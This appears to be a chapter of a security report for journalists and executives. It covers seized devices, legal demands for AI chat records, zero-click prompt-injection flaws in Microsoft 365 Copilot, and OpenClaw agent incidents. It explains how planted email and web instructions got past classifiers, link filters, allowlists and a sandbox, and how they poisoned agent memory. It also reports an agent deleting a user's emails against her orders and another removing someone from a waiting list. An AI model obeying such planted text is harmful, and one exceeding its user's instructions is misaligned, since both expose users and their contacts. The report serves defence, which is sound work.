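So the law protected the data on the laptop after the fingerprint reader had failed to, but it did not undo the harm of the seizure. Natanson told the court that her sources had gone silent and that she could no longer gather information or publish stories. When a spyware operator reads a phone in secret, the victim has no chance to ask a judge for help.

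### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Apple describes Lockdown Mode, in words quoted by 9to5Mac, as protection against "extremely rare and highly sophisticated cyber attacks". It doesn't look for spyware. It makes the phone do less:

- Messages blocks most types of attachment and stops showing previews of links.
- The web browser turns off some complex technologies, so certain sites load slowly or incorrectly.
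- FaceTime blocks calls from people the owner has not recently called, and other Apple services block invitations from strangers.
- The phone has to be unlocked before it will exchange data with a computer or accessory over a cable.
- Nobody can install a configuration profile, a file that changes many of the phone's settings at once.

The first three restrictions make zero-click attacks harder. To preview a picture or link, a phone must process data from a stranger before the owner has touched anything. The code that does this is complicated, and an attacker who knows of a bug in it can send data that exploits the bug to take control of the phone. With previews off, the phone never runs that code, so the attacker can't exploit the bug. Lockdown Mode is thus a deterministic control, and it stops even unknown attacks that depend on a feature it has turned off.

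The cable restriction matters after a phone is seized, because forensic tools usually connect to a locked phone through its charging port and try to extract data or get past the passcode. They can do much less if the phone blocks data connections while locked. This probably explains why the FBI failed with Natanson's iPhone, although the government's statement gives no technical reason.

The Citizen Lab and SHARE both recommend Lockdown Mode to people who may face mercenary spyware. SHARE suggests Advanced Protection for people with newer Android phones, and both groups tell people to install updates. The published findings on the Serbian cases do not show whether Lockdown Mode works, because they do not compare phones with it on to phones with it off. The more direct evidence comes from a single phone, Natanson's iPhone.

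Lockdown Mode makes a reporter's work harder, because sources send files and strangers call. It also leaves legitimate apps with the access their owner gave them. A personal agent that reads a mailbox through an access token can keep reading it while the phone is in Lockdown Mode, and instructions that an attacker plants in an email still reach the agent. OpenAI has a setting with the same name in ChatGPT, but it limits the assistant and doesn't affect the phone.

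### What an agent would add to a lost device

Neither the Serbian investigations nor the Natanson filings describe an agent on a device, so we have to infer its effect from how agents work. Four things an agent may leave on a phone or laptop seem most important.

| What the device may hold | What someone in control of it could gain | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| An open session | Use of the agent and all its permissions, without logging in | Sign the device out from another one |
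| Stored access tokens | Access to connected accounts from elsewhere, until the tokens expire | Cancel each connection with the mail or chat provider |
| Agent memory | Notes on the owner's contacts, worries and plans | Turn memory off, or clear it regularly |
| Conversation history | Old questions, drafts and uploaded documents, ready to search | Delete conversations that are no longer needed |

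How much an AI assistant helps an attacker depends on what access the attacker already has. A Pegasus operator can read the victim's email and chats directly, so an assistant on the same phone exposes few new messages. It may still give the operator access to accounts or files that the phone's own apps do not open, such as an archive on an office server.

Safeguards that rely on the owner's approval would offer very little protection against an attacker who controls the device. If an agent asks for confirmation before it sends a message, the attacker can give it, because they can do anything the user can. They might also be able to change the agent's settings. Withholding a permission from the agent offers some protection, but only until the attacker grants it.

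An agent could make the most difference on the fingerprint-unlocked laptop, where FBI examiners had access to the screen but not yet to a full copy of the storage. An agent left open on such a laptop could search connected accounts, including material never stored on the computer, and summarise the results within minutes. A warrant might forbid investigators from doing this, though it would not constrain a thief or a foreign intelligence service. In the Natanson case, the court's order would have stopped investigators from 21 January onward.

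Some agents run on the owner's computer and store access tokens for the owner's accounts there. Anyone who copies a token may be able to use it from another machine, even after the owner gets the computer back. Changing the email password does not reliably cancel tokens on every service, so the owner should also remove the agent from each account's list of connected programs. This is hard to do in a hurry just after losing a device, and a written list of connected accounts, kept separately from the devices, would help.

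Agent memory could also preserve the contents of disappearing messages, because Signal's timer does not delete notes that another program makes from them. If either Natanson or Perez-Lugones had let an agent read their conversation, a summary might have remained after the messages disappeared from both phones.

Security trainers have begun to give advice about agents. After a coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in nine seconds, Freedom of the Press Foundation advised journalists in *Developer's AI agent nukes live code and backups* to include any agents they use in their threat model, their assessment of who might attack them and how. It recommended giving agents "extremely limited permissions" and as little access to sensitive data as possible. The deletion was an accident and involved no seized device, but the same limits would reduce what someone who seized a device could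 get through its agent.

Routinely clearing old conversations is ordinary housekeeping, but deleting them after a police search has begun may count as destroying evidence. Someone in that position should speak to a lawyer before deleting anything, and can also ask whether it is safe to cancel the agent's access.

### Heppner's conversations with Claude

In one documented case, investigators found an AI assistant's output on seized devices, though the assistant was a chatbot, not an agent. In November 2025, FBI agents searched the Dallas home of Bradley Heppner, a business executive facing federal charges. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026), they found 31 documents that Heppner had generated with Anthropic's Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers.

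His lawyers argued that the documents were confidential under attorney-client privilege, which protects communications between lawyer and client, and the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a court case. But they conceded that Heppner had used Claude without their direction. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that neither protection applied, even though Heppner had later sent the documents to his lawyers.

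The ruling does not establish a general rule that using AI forfeits confidentiality. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several questions the court left open, including what happens when a client uses an assistant on a lawyer's instructions, when the tool is not public, or when the provider has a different privacy policy. A federal court in Michigan reached a contrasting conclusion in a civil case involving someone who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call Rakoff's decision flawed and argue that its reasoning would also deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator, and that it threatens the help people can get from such tools.

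An executive who works through a legal problem with an assistant creates a written record that a court may not protect. A personal agent could create such records without the executive deciding to, for example by summarising a lawyer's email when it goes through the inbox each morning. Rakoff did not rule on that situation. A company can reduce the risk by having its lawyers decide in advance which tools staff may use on legal matters and supervise how they use them.

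### Demands to the AI company

Investigators don't need the device if the company that runs the assistant has what they want. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Thomas Brewster, Forbes, 2025) describes the first publicly known US federal warrant for ChatGPT user data, which a court in Maine unsealed in October 2025. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of websites that hosted child abuse material. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT, so the investigators asked OpenAI for records that would reveal who had written the prompts. They have since arrested a suspect.

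Pfefferkorn (2025) stresses the word "known" in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* because other warrants may still be under seal. Lawyers call this kind of demand a reverse warrant, in which investigators know what someone wrote and want the company to identify the writer. In a later case, the FBI obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant. The FBI could name the account because it already knew who the suspect was, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026). The center sees the two cases as signs that federal agencies get a warrant when they want AI users' data.

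Both were criminal investigations, and neither is evidence that a government has used such a warrant to find a journalist's source. But the procedure does not depend on the crime. A leak investigator who knew a reporter's account could ask for its conversations. An investigator who had only a distinctive text could ask who had written it, which matters most to activists who publish anonymously and use an assistant to edit their work.

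OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) requires US authorities seeking user data to present valid legal process, such as a subpoena, court order or search warrant, except in emergencies. An Irish subsidiary operating under Irish law serves users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area. These rules give a person at risk some protection against improper demands, but neither they nor Lockdown Mode on the person's phone protects against a valid warrant.

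Natanson and the Post could go to court within a week because they knew about the search. When investigators go to the AI company instead, the user may not find out until after the company has handed over the data. The warrant for the Grok prompts was still under seal when the Stanford center wrote about it in March 2026. Until a court lifts the secrecy, the company may be the only party able to object. A reporter can prepare by keeping sources' names out of the assistant and not connecting it to the mailbox that receives their tips.

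## Reading rights: data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot

In tests in 2025 and 2026, security researchers took private data out of Microsoft 365 by sending the victim a single email. This worked if the victim used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams that answers questions by searching its user's mail, chats and files. An attacker may therefore be able to get at someone's work mail without a warrant, a seized laptop or spyware.

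Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported the first of these flaws to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June as EchoLeak. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more flaws, which the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, published on 3 December 2026. Microsoft has fixed all of these flaws, and the team knew of no malicious use of any of them.

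### From an unread email to a theft

When a user asks Copilot a question, software first searches the user's data for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the language model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search covers the mailbox, files in OneDrive, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to Aim Labs' report on EchoLeak by Itay Ravia (2025).

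EchoLeak and ReLeak both exploit this search. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the user later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, the search retrieves the email along with genuine documents. The model follows the instructions, picks out something private and puts it where other software will send it to the attacker. The user does not have to open the email, click on anything or approve a request.

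Whether the search brings up the attacker's email depends on what the user asks, but this gave little protection, since Aim Labs' test email came up for questions on various topics. The sender's address made no difference either. Only employees could use a company's Copilot, but anyone who could email an employee could add text to the material it searched.

### The safeguards that failed against EchoLeak

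Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program meant to detect prompt injections in incoming text and keep them from reaching the model. It did not recognise Aim Labs' email as an attack. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of good training examples, because planted instructions can be about any subject and in any tone or language.

Once the email was in the model's input, nothing stopped it from influencing what Copilot did with the company's own documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and argues that a message from outside the organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it. Willison considers this the basic problem of prompt injection and saw no need for a new term, so they disagree mostly about the name. Ravia's version also points to a remedy, because the software around the model can identify which emails came from outside, even if the model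 cannot.

The remaining safeguards were supposed to keep the data from leaving. A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the server at that address can read it. Copilot therefore removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter did not cover every way of writing a link. Pictures were a greater danger, because a browser loads them without a click. Microsoft allowed the browser to load pictures only from a list of approved sites, nearly all its own. But one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from other addresses on request, so the data could reach the attacker through it.

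Copilot normally shows which documents it used, which might have alerted an attentive user to a strange email, but the researchers got around this too.

The link filter and the list of approved sites were both deterministic controls, and they worked in the cases their programmers had foreseen. Once someone finds a gap in such a control, engineers can close it permanently, whereas a classifier will always miss some attacks. But a large company's web services have many places where a gap could go unnoticed.

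*EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral (2025), reports that these failures together let an outsider take data with one email and without logging in. EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's input at the time, including the earlier conversation and any documents the search had retrieved. This is less than the whole mailbox, but the search picks out the documents most relevant to the user's work that day. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws by how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they allow.

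Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began repairs in early spring 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Its statement about attacks is better evidence than the researchers' own, because Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting or user caution would have prevented the theft.

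### Three new ways out in ReLeak

By summer 2026, Microsoft had changed its defences and Copilot had gained new abilities. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Antipov (2026) reports that Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task, and that the new abilities had added ways for data to leak. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's classifier blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. The attacks differed in what happened after the model followed the instructions in the email.

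One attack again used a picture in Copilot's answer. The browser requested the picture from Microsoft's search service, Bing, which passed the request and the data in it to the researchers' server. Bing had been on the list of approved sites in 2025, so a rule limiting the browser to trusted sites would not have stopped the attack. Microsoft closed this route on 15 November 2026.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. Copilot saved a file containing a link with private data in it, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, without anyone opening the file. Being careful about opening attachments doesn't help when the assistant writes the file and a server reads it.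 A company monitoring traffic from its employees' laptops would probably have missed the theft, because the data left from Microsoft's servers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 11 November.

The most direct attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers got around this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this flaw first, on 17 September. A review raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov could not yet confirm public scores for the other two flaws.

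The sandbox failure matters to anyone who relies on a vendor's description of its product. Because Copilot did not work as described, a company's security staff could have read the documentation, reasonably but wrongly concluded that code run by Copilot could not leak data, and approved the feature for use with the board's papers.

### Emailed login codes

A mailbox also receives messages that give access to other accounts, such as the one-time codes that many services email as a second login step. SearchLeak, a flaw that Varonis Threat Labs published on 15 June 2026, could expose these codes. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), an attacker could also have taken calendar details and indexed files.

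SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, so it was not a zero-click attack. The usual advice to check where a link leads would have helped little, because this one led to a genuine Microsoft site. After the click, Copilot treated text in the link as a request, searched the data the victim could open and sent the results out.

An attacker who has the password to someone's social media account, file store or private mailbox elsewhere can log in if they can also read the login code sent by email. The codes usually expire within minutes, which limits the danger but does not remove it. A security key or an authenticator app avoids the problem because neither puts a code in the mailbox. Using one seems worthwhile for anyone who connects an assistant to their email, even if the assistant has no known flaw.

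Severity scores are a poor guide to this kind of harm. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, scoring it lower because the user has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the basis that it needed no user action. Microsoft seems to be right about the click. But neither score reflects whose mailbox is exposed or which other accounts the codes in it would open.

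### Planted instructions in memory

Varonis also found CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws in Copilot with a severity score of 8.8. One flaw affected Copilot's memory, the permanent notes it keeps about a user. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page prepared by an attacker, the page could add the attacker's instructions to those notes. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the altered memory survived password changes, cancelled login sessions and device re-enrolment.

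These usual responses to a break-in shut out an intruder who has a password, a session or a device. An attacker who has altered the assistant's memory needs none of these, because the assistant reads the altered notes again when the legitimate owner logs back in. The owner has to look through the notes and delete the false ones, or clear the memory altogether.

The danger also depended on which other services the user had connected to Copilot. The researchers could take what the user had told Copilot in conversation, but they could reach Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar only if the user had connected them.

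Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of abuse. TechRadar could not find out what Microsoft had changed, so it is unclear whether the fix also removed any instructions already in a user's memory. People at risk who used Copilot's memory before August 2026 have a reason to check it.

### Flaw, repair, new flaw

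Faisal reports that Cato's researchers judged that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed all three ReLeak flaws before the team published them. According to its advisory, customers do not need to do anything because the changes are on Microsoft's side.

| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Reported | Repaired | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 |
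| SearchLeak | Click a link | Before 15 June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 |
| CoSnitch, memory part | Have Copilot summarise a web page | December 2025 | Mid-August 2026 | 8.8 for the whole chain |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Ask Copilot a question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |
| ReLeak, created files | Ask Copilot a question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Not confirmed |
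| ReLeak, picture through Bing | Ask Copilot a question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Not confirmed |

The code interpreter flaw took between four and seven weeks to repair, the other two ReLeak flaws took between about 12 and 16 weeks, and CoSnitch took eight months. During that time, anyone else who found one of these flaws could have used it, and users could not take precautions against flaws they did not know about. Keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has repaired it is still the sensible course, because publishing it earlier would have told every attacker about it.

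The researchers' complaint is well supported. SearchLeak had already used Bing to carry data out, though it needed a click from the victim. Weeks later, ReLeak used a similar route without the click. SearchLeak also reused a technique from Reprompt, an earlier flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, SearchLeak's finders write that they were surprised the technique worked again in the business version, which is supposed to have additional protections.

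Cato has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security products for AI, and the EchoLeak report ends by recommending the team's own safeguards. The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. For ReLeak, the researchers directed AI agents that wrote tests, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next round, which let them try far more than a small team could by hand. Some of the new findings may therefore reflect better searching rather than a worse product. Microsoft can use the same kind of testing before it releases a feature, and its customers might reasonably ask whether it does.

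Even so, Microsoft's repairs closed only particular routes for stealing data. Cato's complaint concerns an earlier step, in which Copilot treats a stranger's email as an instruction, and that step worked in both 2025 and 2026. As long as it does, each new ability Microsoft gives Copilot may also give attackers a new way to extract data. Researchers also found a comparable flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT.

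Reddy and Gujral propose several remedies, including better filters, stricter browser rules and a clearer separation of the texts in the model's input. The most promising is provenance-based access control, in which software tracks where each piece of text came from and limits what it can affect. If an answer drew on an email from outside the company, for example, the software could refuse to let Copilot load pictures, save files with links or run code during that task. Properly built, such a rule would have stopped all three ReLeak attacks without having to recognise the email as hostile. It would also restrict many useful tasks, because much of an executive's mail comes from outside the company, and this gives a vendor that wants its assistant to seem capable some reason to prefer filters.

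### Why an executive or reporter has more to lose

Keir Giles's attackers needed weeks to get into his mail, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak would have needed only the victim's email address. Many reporters publish theirs, and an executive's is often easy to guess from a colleague's. According to Herley, the effort that targeted attacks require protects most people from them. That effort largely disappears if one message is enough and the attack doesn't depend on a mistake that better training could prevent. The attacker still needs considerable skill to find such a flaw before the vendor fixes it.

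Copilot can open whatever its user can open, so the damage from an attack grows with the user's seniority. A junior employee's assistant may find a team's meeting notes, while a finance director's may find unannounced results, salary negotiations and letters from the company's lawyers. Executives also tend to collect permissions as they move between jobs, and they are rarely asked to give any up. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, published by Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT) after SearchLeak, recommends reviewing access permissions in Microsoft 365. This limits the loss from flaws that nobody has found yet.

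If an attacker stole a reporter's messages through Copilot, the reporter's sources might get no warning. Hannah Natanson's sources went silent after the FBI searched her home, but sources who did not know of a theft would keep writing to an address that was no longer safe. If Microsoft later found traces of the theft, it could notify its customer, but probably not the people whose messages the attacker had read.

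BeyondMachines advises users to delete messages containing instructions that make little sense, so that the assistant does not load them. This is sound in principle, because Copilot cannot retrieve an email that is no longer there, but it is unreliable in practice. The attack works on mail the user has not read, and a reporter cannot delete every odd message from a stranger when some of them are tips.

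It would be safer to keep strangers' mail and confidential material in separate accounts and let the assistant search only one of them. An assistant that reads only the public tips address could still expose the people who write to that address, but not years of correspondence with established sources. An assistant that searches only an internal archive is much less likely to come across planted instructions. A colleague can undo this separation by forwarding a tip to the internal account, because any instructions in the tip go with it.

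## Chat and device rights: the OpenClaw incidents

Microsoft could fix Copilot for all its customers at once because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people install on their own computers, so each owner has to install the fixes. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it as Clawdbot. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. A foundation now runs the project. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) noted the project's first anniversary in November.

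The owner talks to OpenClaw through an ordinary messaging app. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a program called the gateway, which runs on the owner's machine and connects to apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. The gateway combines each message from the owner with the chat history, add-ons and permitted tools, and passes everything to a language model. The owner chooses the model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*. OpenClaw also keeps a lasting memory, so it can continue a task over many conversations.

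OpenClaw can run commands on the computer, so it can do nearly anything the owner could do at the keyboard. VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, warns that an attack on the agent puts the whole system at risk unless the owner isolates the agent. Owners can also connect phones and other computers, which may give the agent access to cameras and contact lists.

Investigators have caught criminals exploiting two weaknesses in OpenClaw, the private files it keeps on the computer and the marketplace where owners find add-ons. Researchers found most of the other problems by scanning the internet or attacking their own installations.

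### Control panels open to the internet

The gateway has a control panel that should be accessible only from the computer it runs on. On 31 January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 of these panels that anyone could reach. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, attributes the exposure to faulty configuration, installation on cloud servers and owners who opened the panel deliberately. For remote access, the project's documentation recommends an encrypted connection instead.

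Most of the reachable panels Censys saw still required a secret token for access. SecurityScorecard, another security company, found 40,214 exposed installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that attackers could have run commands on 12,812 of them. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches. Infosecurity Magazine treats this as a sign that attacks had already begun, but the link does not show that intruders got in through OpenClaw.

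Later totals differ widely. For the end of March, longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070, while *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 500,000. The number that strangers could take over varied much less, from 12,812 in February to more than 15,000 in late March. All these counts predate OpenClaw 2.0, which came out on 31 August and changed the installation process and security features, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

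This kind of scan finds computers without showing who owns them, so an attacker interested in one journalist would still have to work out which panel belonged to that journalist. That might be easy only if something else at the same address, such as a personal website, identified the owner.

### Agent files stolen by ordinary malware

Hudson Rock tracks infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and files from a computer. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hudson Rock had found one that took an OpenClaw owner's configuration and memory files. This was a real infection, but Hudson Rock describes only one victim. The malware had no special component for OpenClaw and took the agent's folder while collecting many kinds of files.

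The stolen files contained the victim's email address, the private cryptographic key that identifies their device, and the gateway token, which gives access to the agent. Hudson Rock warns that a thief could use the private key to pose as the victim's device. With the token, the thief could connect to the agent remotely if its control panel was open to the internet. Requiring a token therefore protects an exposed panel much less once malware has been on the computer.

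Hudson Rock did not publish the contents of the memory files, but expects such files to hold daily logs of the owner's activities, private messages and appointments. Changing a password after the theft does not make this information secret again. If a reporter's agent has noted who supplied a document, the thief can get the source's name from the notes without searching the reporter's mailbox.

An update to OpenClaw could make this kind of theft harder but probably not impossible. The agent has to read its own files, and malware running under the owner's account can often read them too. After an infection, the owner should replace the gateway token and device key and cancel the agent's access to every connected account.

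### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are packages of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached. Most owners get them from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that an add-on has the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious one can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

In early February, Koi (2026), another security company, used its own OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones, about 12% of the total, and 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 add-ons, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

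On Macs, the main campaign tried to get owners to install an infostealer that takes saved passwords, documents, Telegram sessions and chat logs. A stolen session can let a thief use an account without logging in. The criminals were probably after money, since many of the add-ons posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders. Koi reports no attempt to reach a particular person, but the malware takes the same files from everyone who installs it. Seventeen of the add-ons claimed to connect the agent to Gmail and other Google services, a feature an executive or reporter might well want.

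OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every add-on. ClawHub approves add-ons that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. VirusTotal scans them all again each day. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because an add-on can direct the agent to do harm in plain language that contains no virus.

Unit 42 found five malicious add-ons that the new screening had failed to block between February and May. Three delivered malware and two used the agents for financial schemes. ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts behind them, and in June it announced further screening with NVIDIA. Koi's figure of 824 came from an audit of the whole marketplace, while Unit 42 described only selected cases that had got through, so the drop to five does not measure the improvement. Koi and Unit 42 also share a commercial interest, since Unit 42's parent company,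 Palo Alto Networks, offers Koi's software as one of its products.

An owner can avoid this danger by not installing add-ons from strangers. The agent is then less useful, but the owner does not have to judge whether an add-on is safe.

### ClawJacked and similar flaws

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes ClawJacked, a flaw that researchers disclosed on 26 February 2026. Any website could have used it to take over the agent of an owner who visited the site, without needing an add-on. OpenClaw trusted connections from the owner's computer and relaxed its checks on passwords and new devices for them. Web pages open in the owner's browser also run on that computer, so OpenClaw trusted their connections too.

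In the demonstration, the researchers gained full control of the agent, and the owner would have seen nothing unusual. An attacker could have used the agent to read private messages, copy files and run commands on connected devices. Oasis Security reported no real attacks. OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, in less than 24 hours.

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a separate flaw, fixed in version 2026.1.29, that also let a malicious web page take control. In August, Waqas (2026) reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that websites could plant lasting instructions in agents through a configuration flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw. In all three cases, a stranger's web page could reach supposedly private software through the owner's browser. Running the agent on a computer that nobody uses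 for browsing would reduce this risk but would not protect the agent from hostile text in email.

### An agent that answered a false colleague

Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested whether an OpenClaw agent would fall for tricks that work on people. The company gave the agent a Gmail inbox full of invented business data and tried two sets of instructions, the stricter of which required it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. The tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both of which now have successors.

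In one test, someone posing as the agent's team lead wrote from an outside address and asked for login details. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and server credentials. In another, it sent an outsider a list of 247 customers with their contact details and contract dates. The agent failed both tests under both sets of instructions.

The agent handled technical tricks much better. When a malicious application asked for access to its Google account, it checked where the request led and stopped before giving permission. The group that deceived Keir Giles later used a similar request against people. But this agent would have protected poorly against the group's slower approach, because it did not ask the team lead whether the message was genuine, as a cautious colleague might have.

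Varonis distinguishes this kind of deception from prompt injection because the email makes a believable request and the agent fails to check who is asking. Adding warnings to the agent's instructions helped in the easier tests but did not reliably protect the login details. Varonis recommends limiting what the agent can search when an outsider's email has prompted the task. For a reporter, that might mean letting the agent answer a stranger's question about a published article but not open the folder with interview notes.

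*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) similarly concluded that limits are needed outside the model. Its researchers tampered with the stored add-ons, identity and knowledge of a live OpenClaw agent that had access to Gmail. The attacks had high success rates with all four models tested, and the researchers considered the weaknesses inherent in the agent's design. Both studies were demonstrations, and no single update can fix the weaknesses they found.

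### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known OpenClaw incident involved no attacker. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how her agent had deleted emails against her orders. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's posts. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation to fit the model's input, a step called compaction. By her account, the compressed version no longer contained her instruction.

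The agent began deleting emails, and Yue tried and failed to stop it remotely. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting it, as if she were "defusing a bomb", and stopped the deletion by shutting down the programs there.

It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central mentions hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself, who acknowledged that she might have missed something.

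Her explanation fits the way these agents work. An instruction in a chat may drop out when the model's input gets too long, and the model may not follow it even if it remains. The agent later told Yue that it had saved the rule in its memory, but the model may ignore a saved rule too. If her mail connection had not included permission to delete, the agent could not have deleted her emails.

Yue was close enough to run to the computer, but a travelling journalist may not be, so they should know how to cancel the agent's access from their email account settings. An agent that oversteps can also harm people other than its user. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly removed someone from a waiting list.

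### Messages from the real account

An intruder who controls an agent with chat rights can write to the owner's contacts from the owner's real account. People often judge a suspicious message by the sender's address or phone number, which in this case is correct. The message may also appear in a conversation that has gone on for years. Giles's attackers had to invent an official and copy in false government addresses to make their first email believable. An intruder using the account of someone Giles knew could have skipped both steps.

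The agent can also read the earlier conversation, so the intruder can see what the two people last discussed, and the model can imitate the owner's writing style. A source who receives a question about a leaked document in their usual chat with a reporter has little reason to doubt it, and the agent can read the reply there. A company's finance officer might likewise approve a payment because the request came through a familiar chat.

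Researchers have demonstrated part of this with other agents. In a Columbia University experiment summarised in *Phishing for Agents*, the attackers' goals included getting an agent to send deceptive emails from its user's address. Varonis warns that such messages can get past technical filters and colleagues' suspicion. When OpenClaw announced the add-on scans, it also said that a malicious add-on could send messages on the owner's behalf.

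Hudson Rock, Koi and Unit 42 describe real malware, but none of them reports a case in which an attacker used a victim's OpenClaw agent to deceive the victim's contacts. Such cases may have gone unpublished. A contact who believes a false message has no reason to report it, and the owner may see only a message that their own agent sent. Attackers can also get into a real account in other ways, such as through the stolen Telegram sessions, so a victim might never learn whether the agent was responsible.

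Varonis suggests requiring a person's approval before the agent writes to someone for the first time. This makes it harder to send stolen data to a stranger but does not protect existing contacts, who are most likely to believe a false message. Letting the agent only draft messages and leaving the sending to the owner would be safer, provided that software enforces the limit. The agent could also have its own account, so that contacts know which messages come from it. A reporter and a source can also agree to confirm by phone any request for names or documents, even when it comes from a familiar account.

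### Running an agent or using a company's service

OpenClaw keeps its memory and configuration files on the owner's computer, and some people at risk may prefer it for that reason. But if the owner chooses ChatGPT or Claude as the model, the text of every email the agent reads goes to OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenClaw 2.0 looks for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription during installation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). It also looks for models on the owner's computer, and if the owner uses one of these, the text can stay there.

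| | OpenClaw with a company's model | OpenClaw with a local model | A company's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's memory is | The owner's computer or a rented server | The owner's computer or a rented server | The company's servers |
| Who receives the text it reads | The model company | No model company | The company |
| Who has to install repairs | The owner | The owner | Usually the company |
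| Who might have to hand over records | The owner, the model company and any hosting company | The owner and any hosting company | The company and the owner |

In all three arrangements, the email provider still holds the original emails.

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed ClawJacked much faster than Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaws, though the update protected only owners who installed it. However, 凤凰网 reports that the project released nothing for nearly seven weeks before version 2.0, because it had outgrown its structure and release process. The new version, which had 933 contributors, reworked the agent's permissions.

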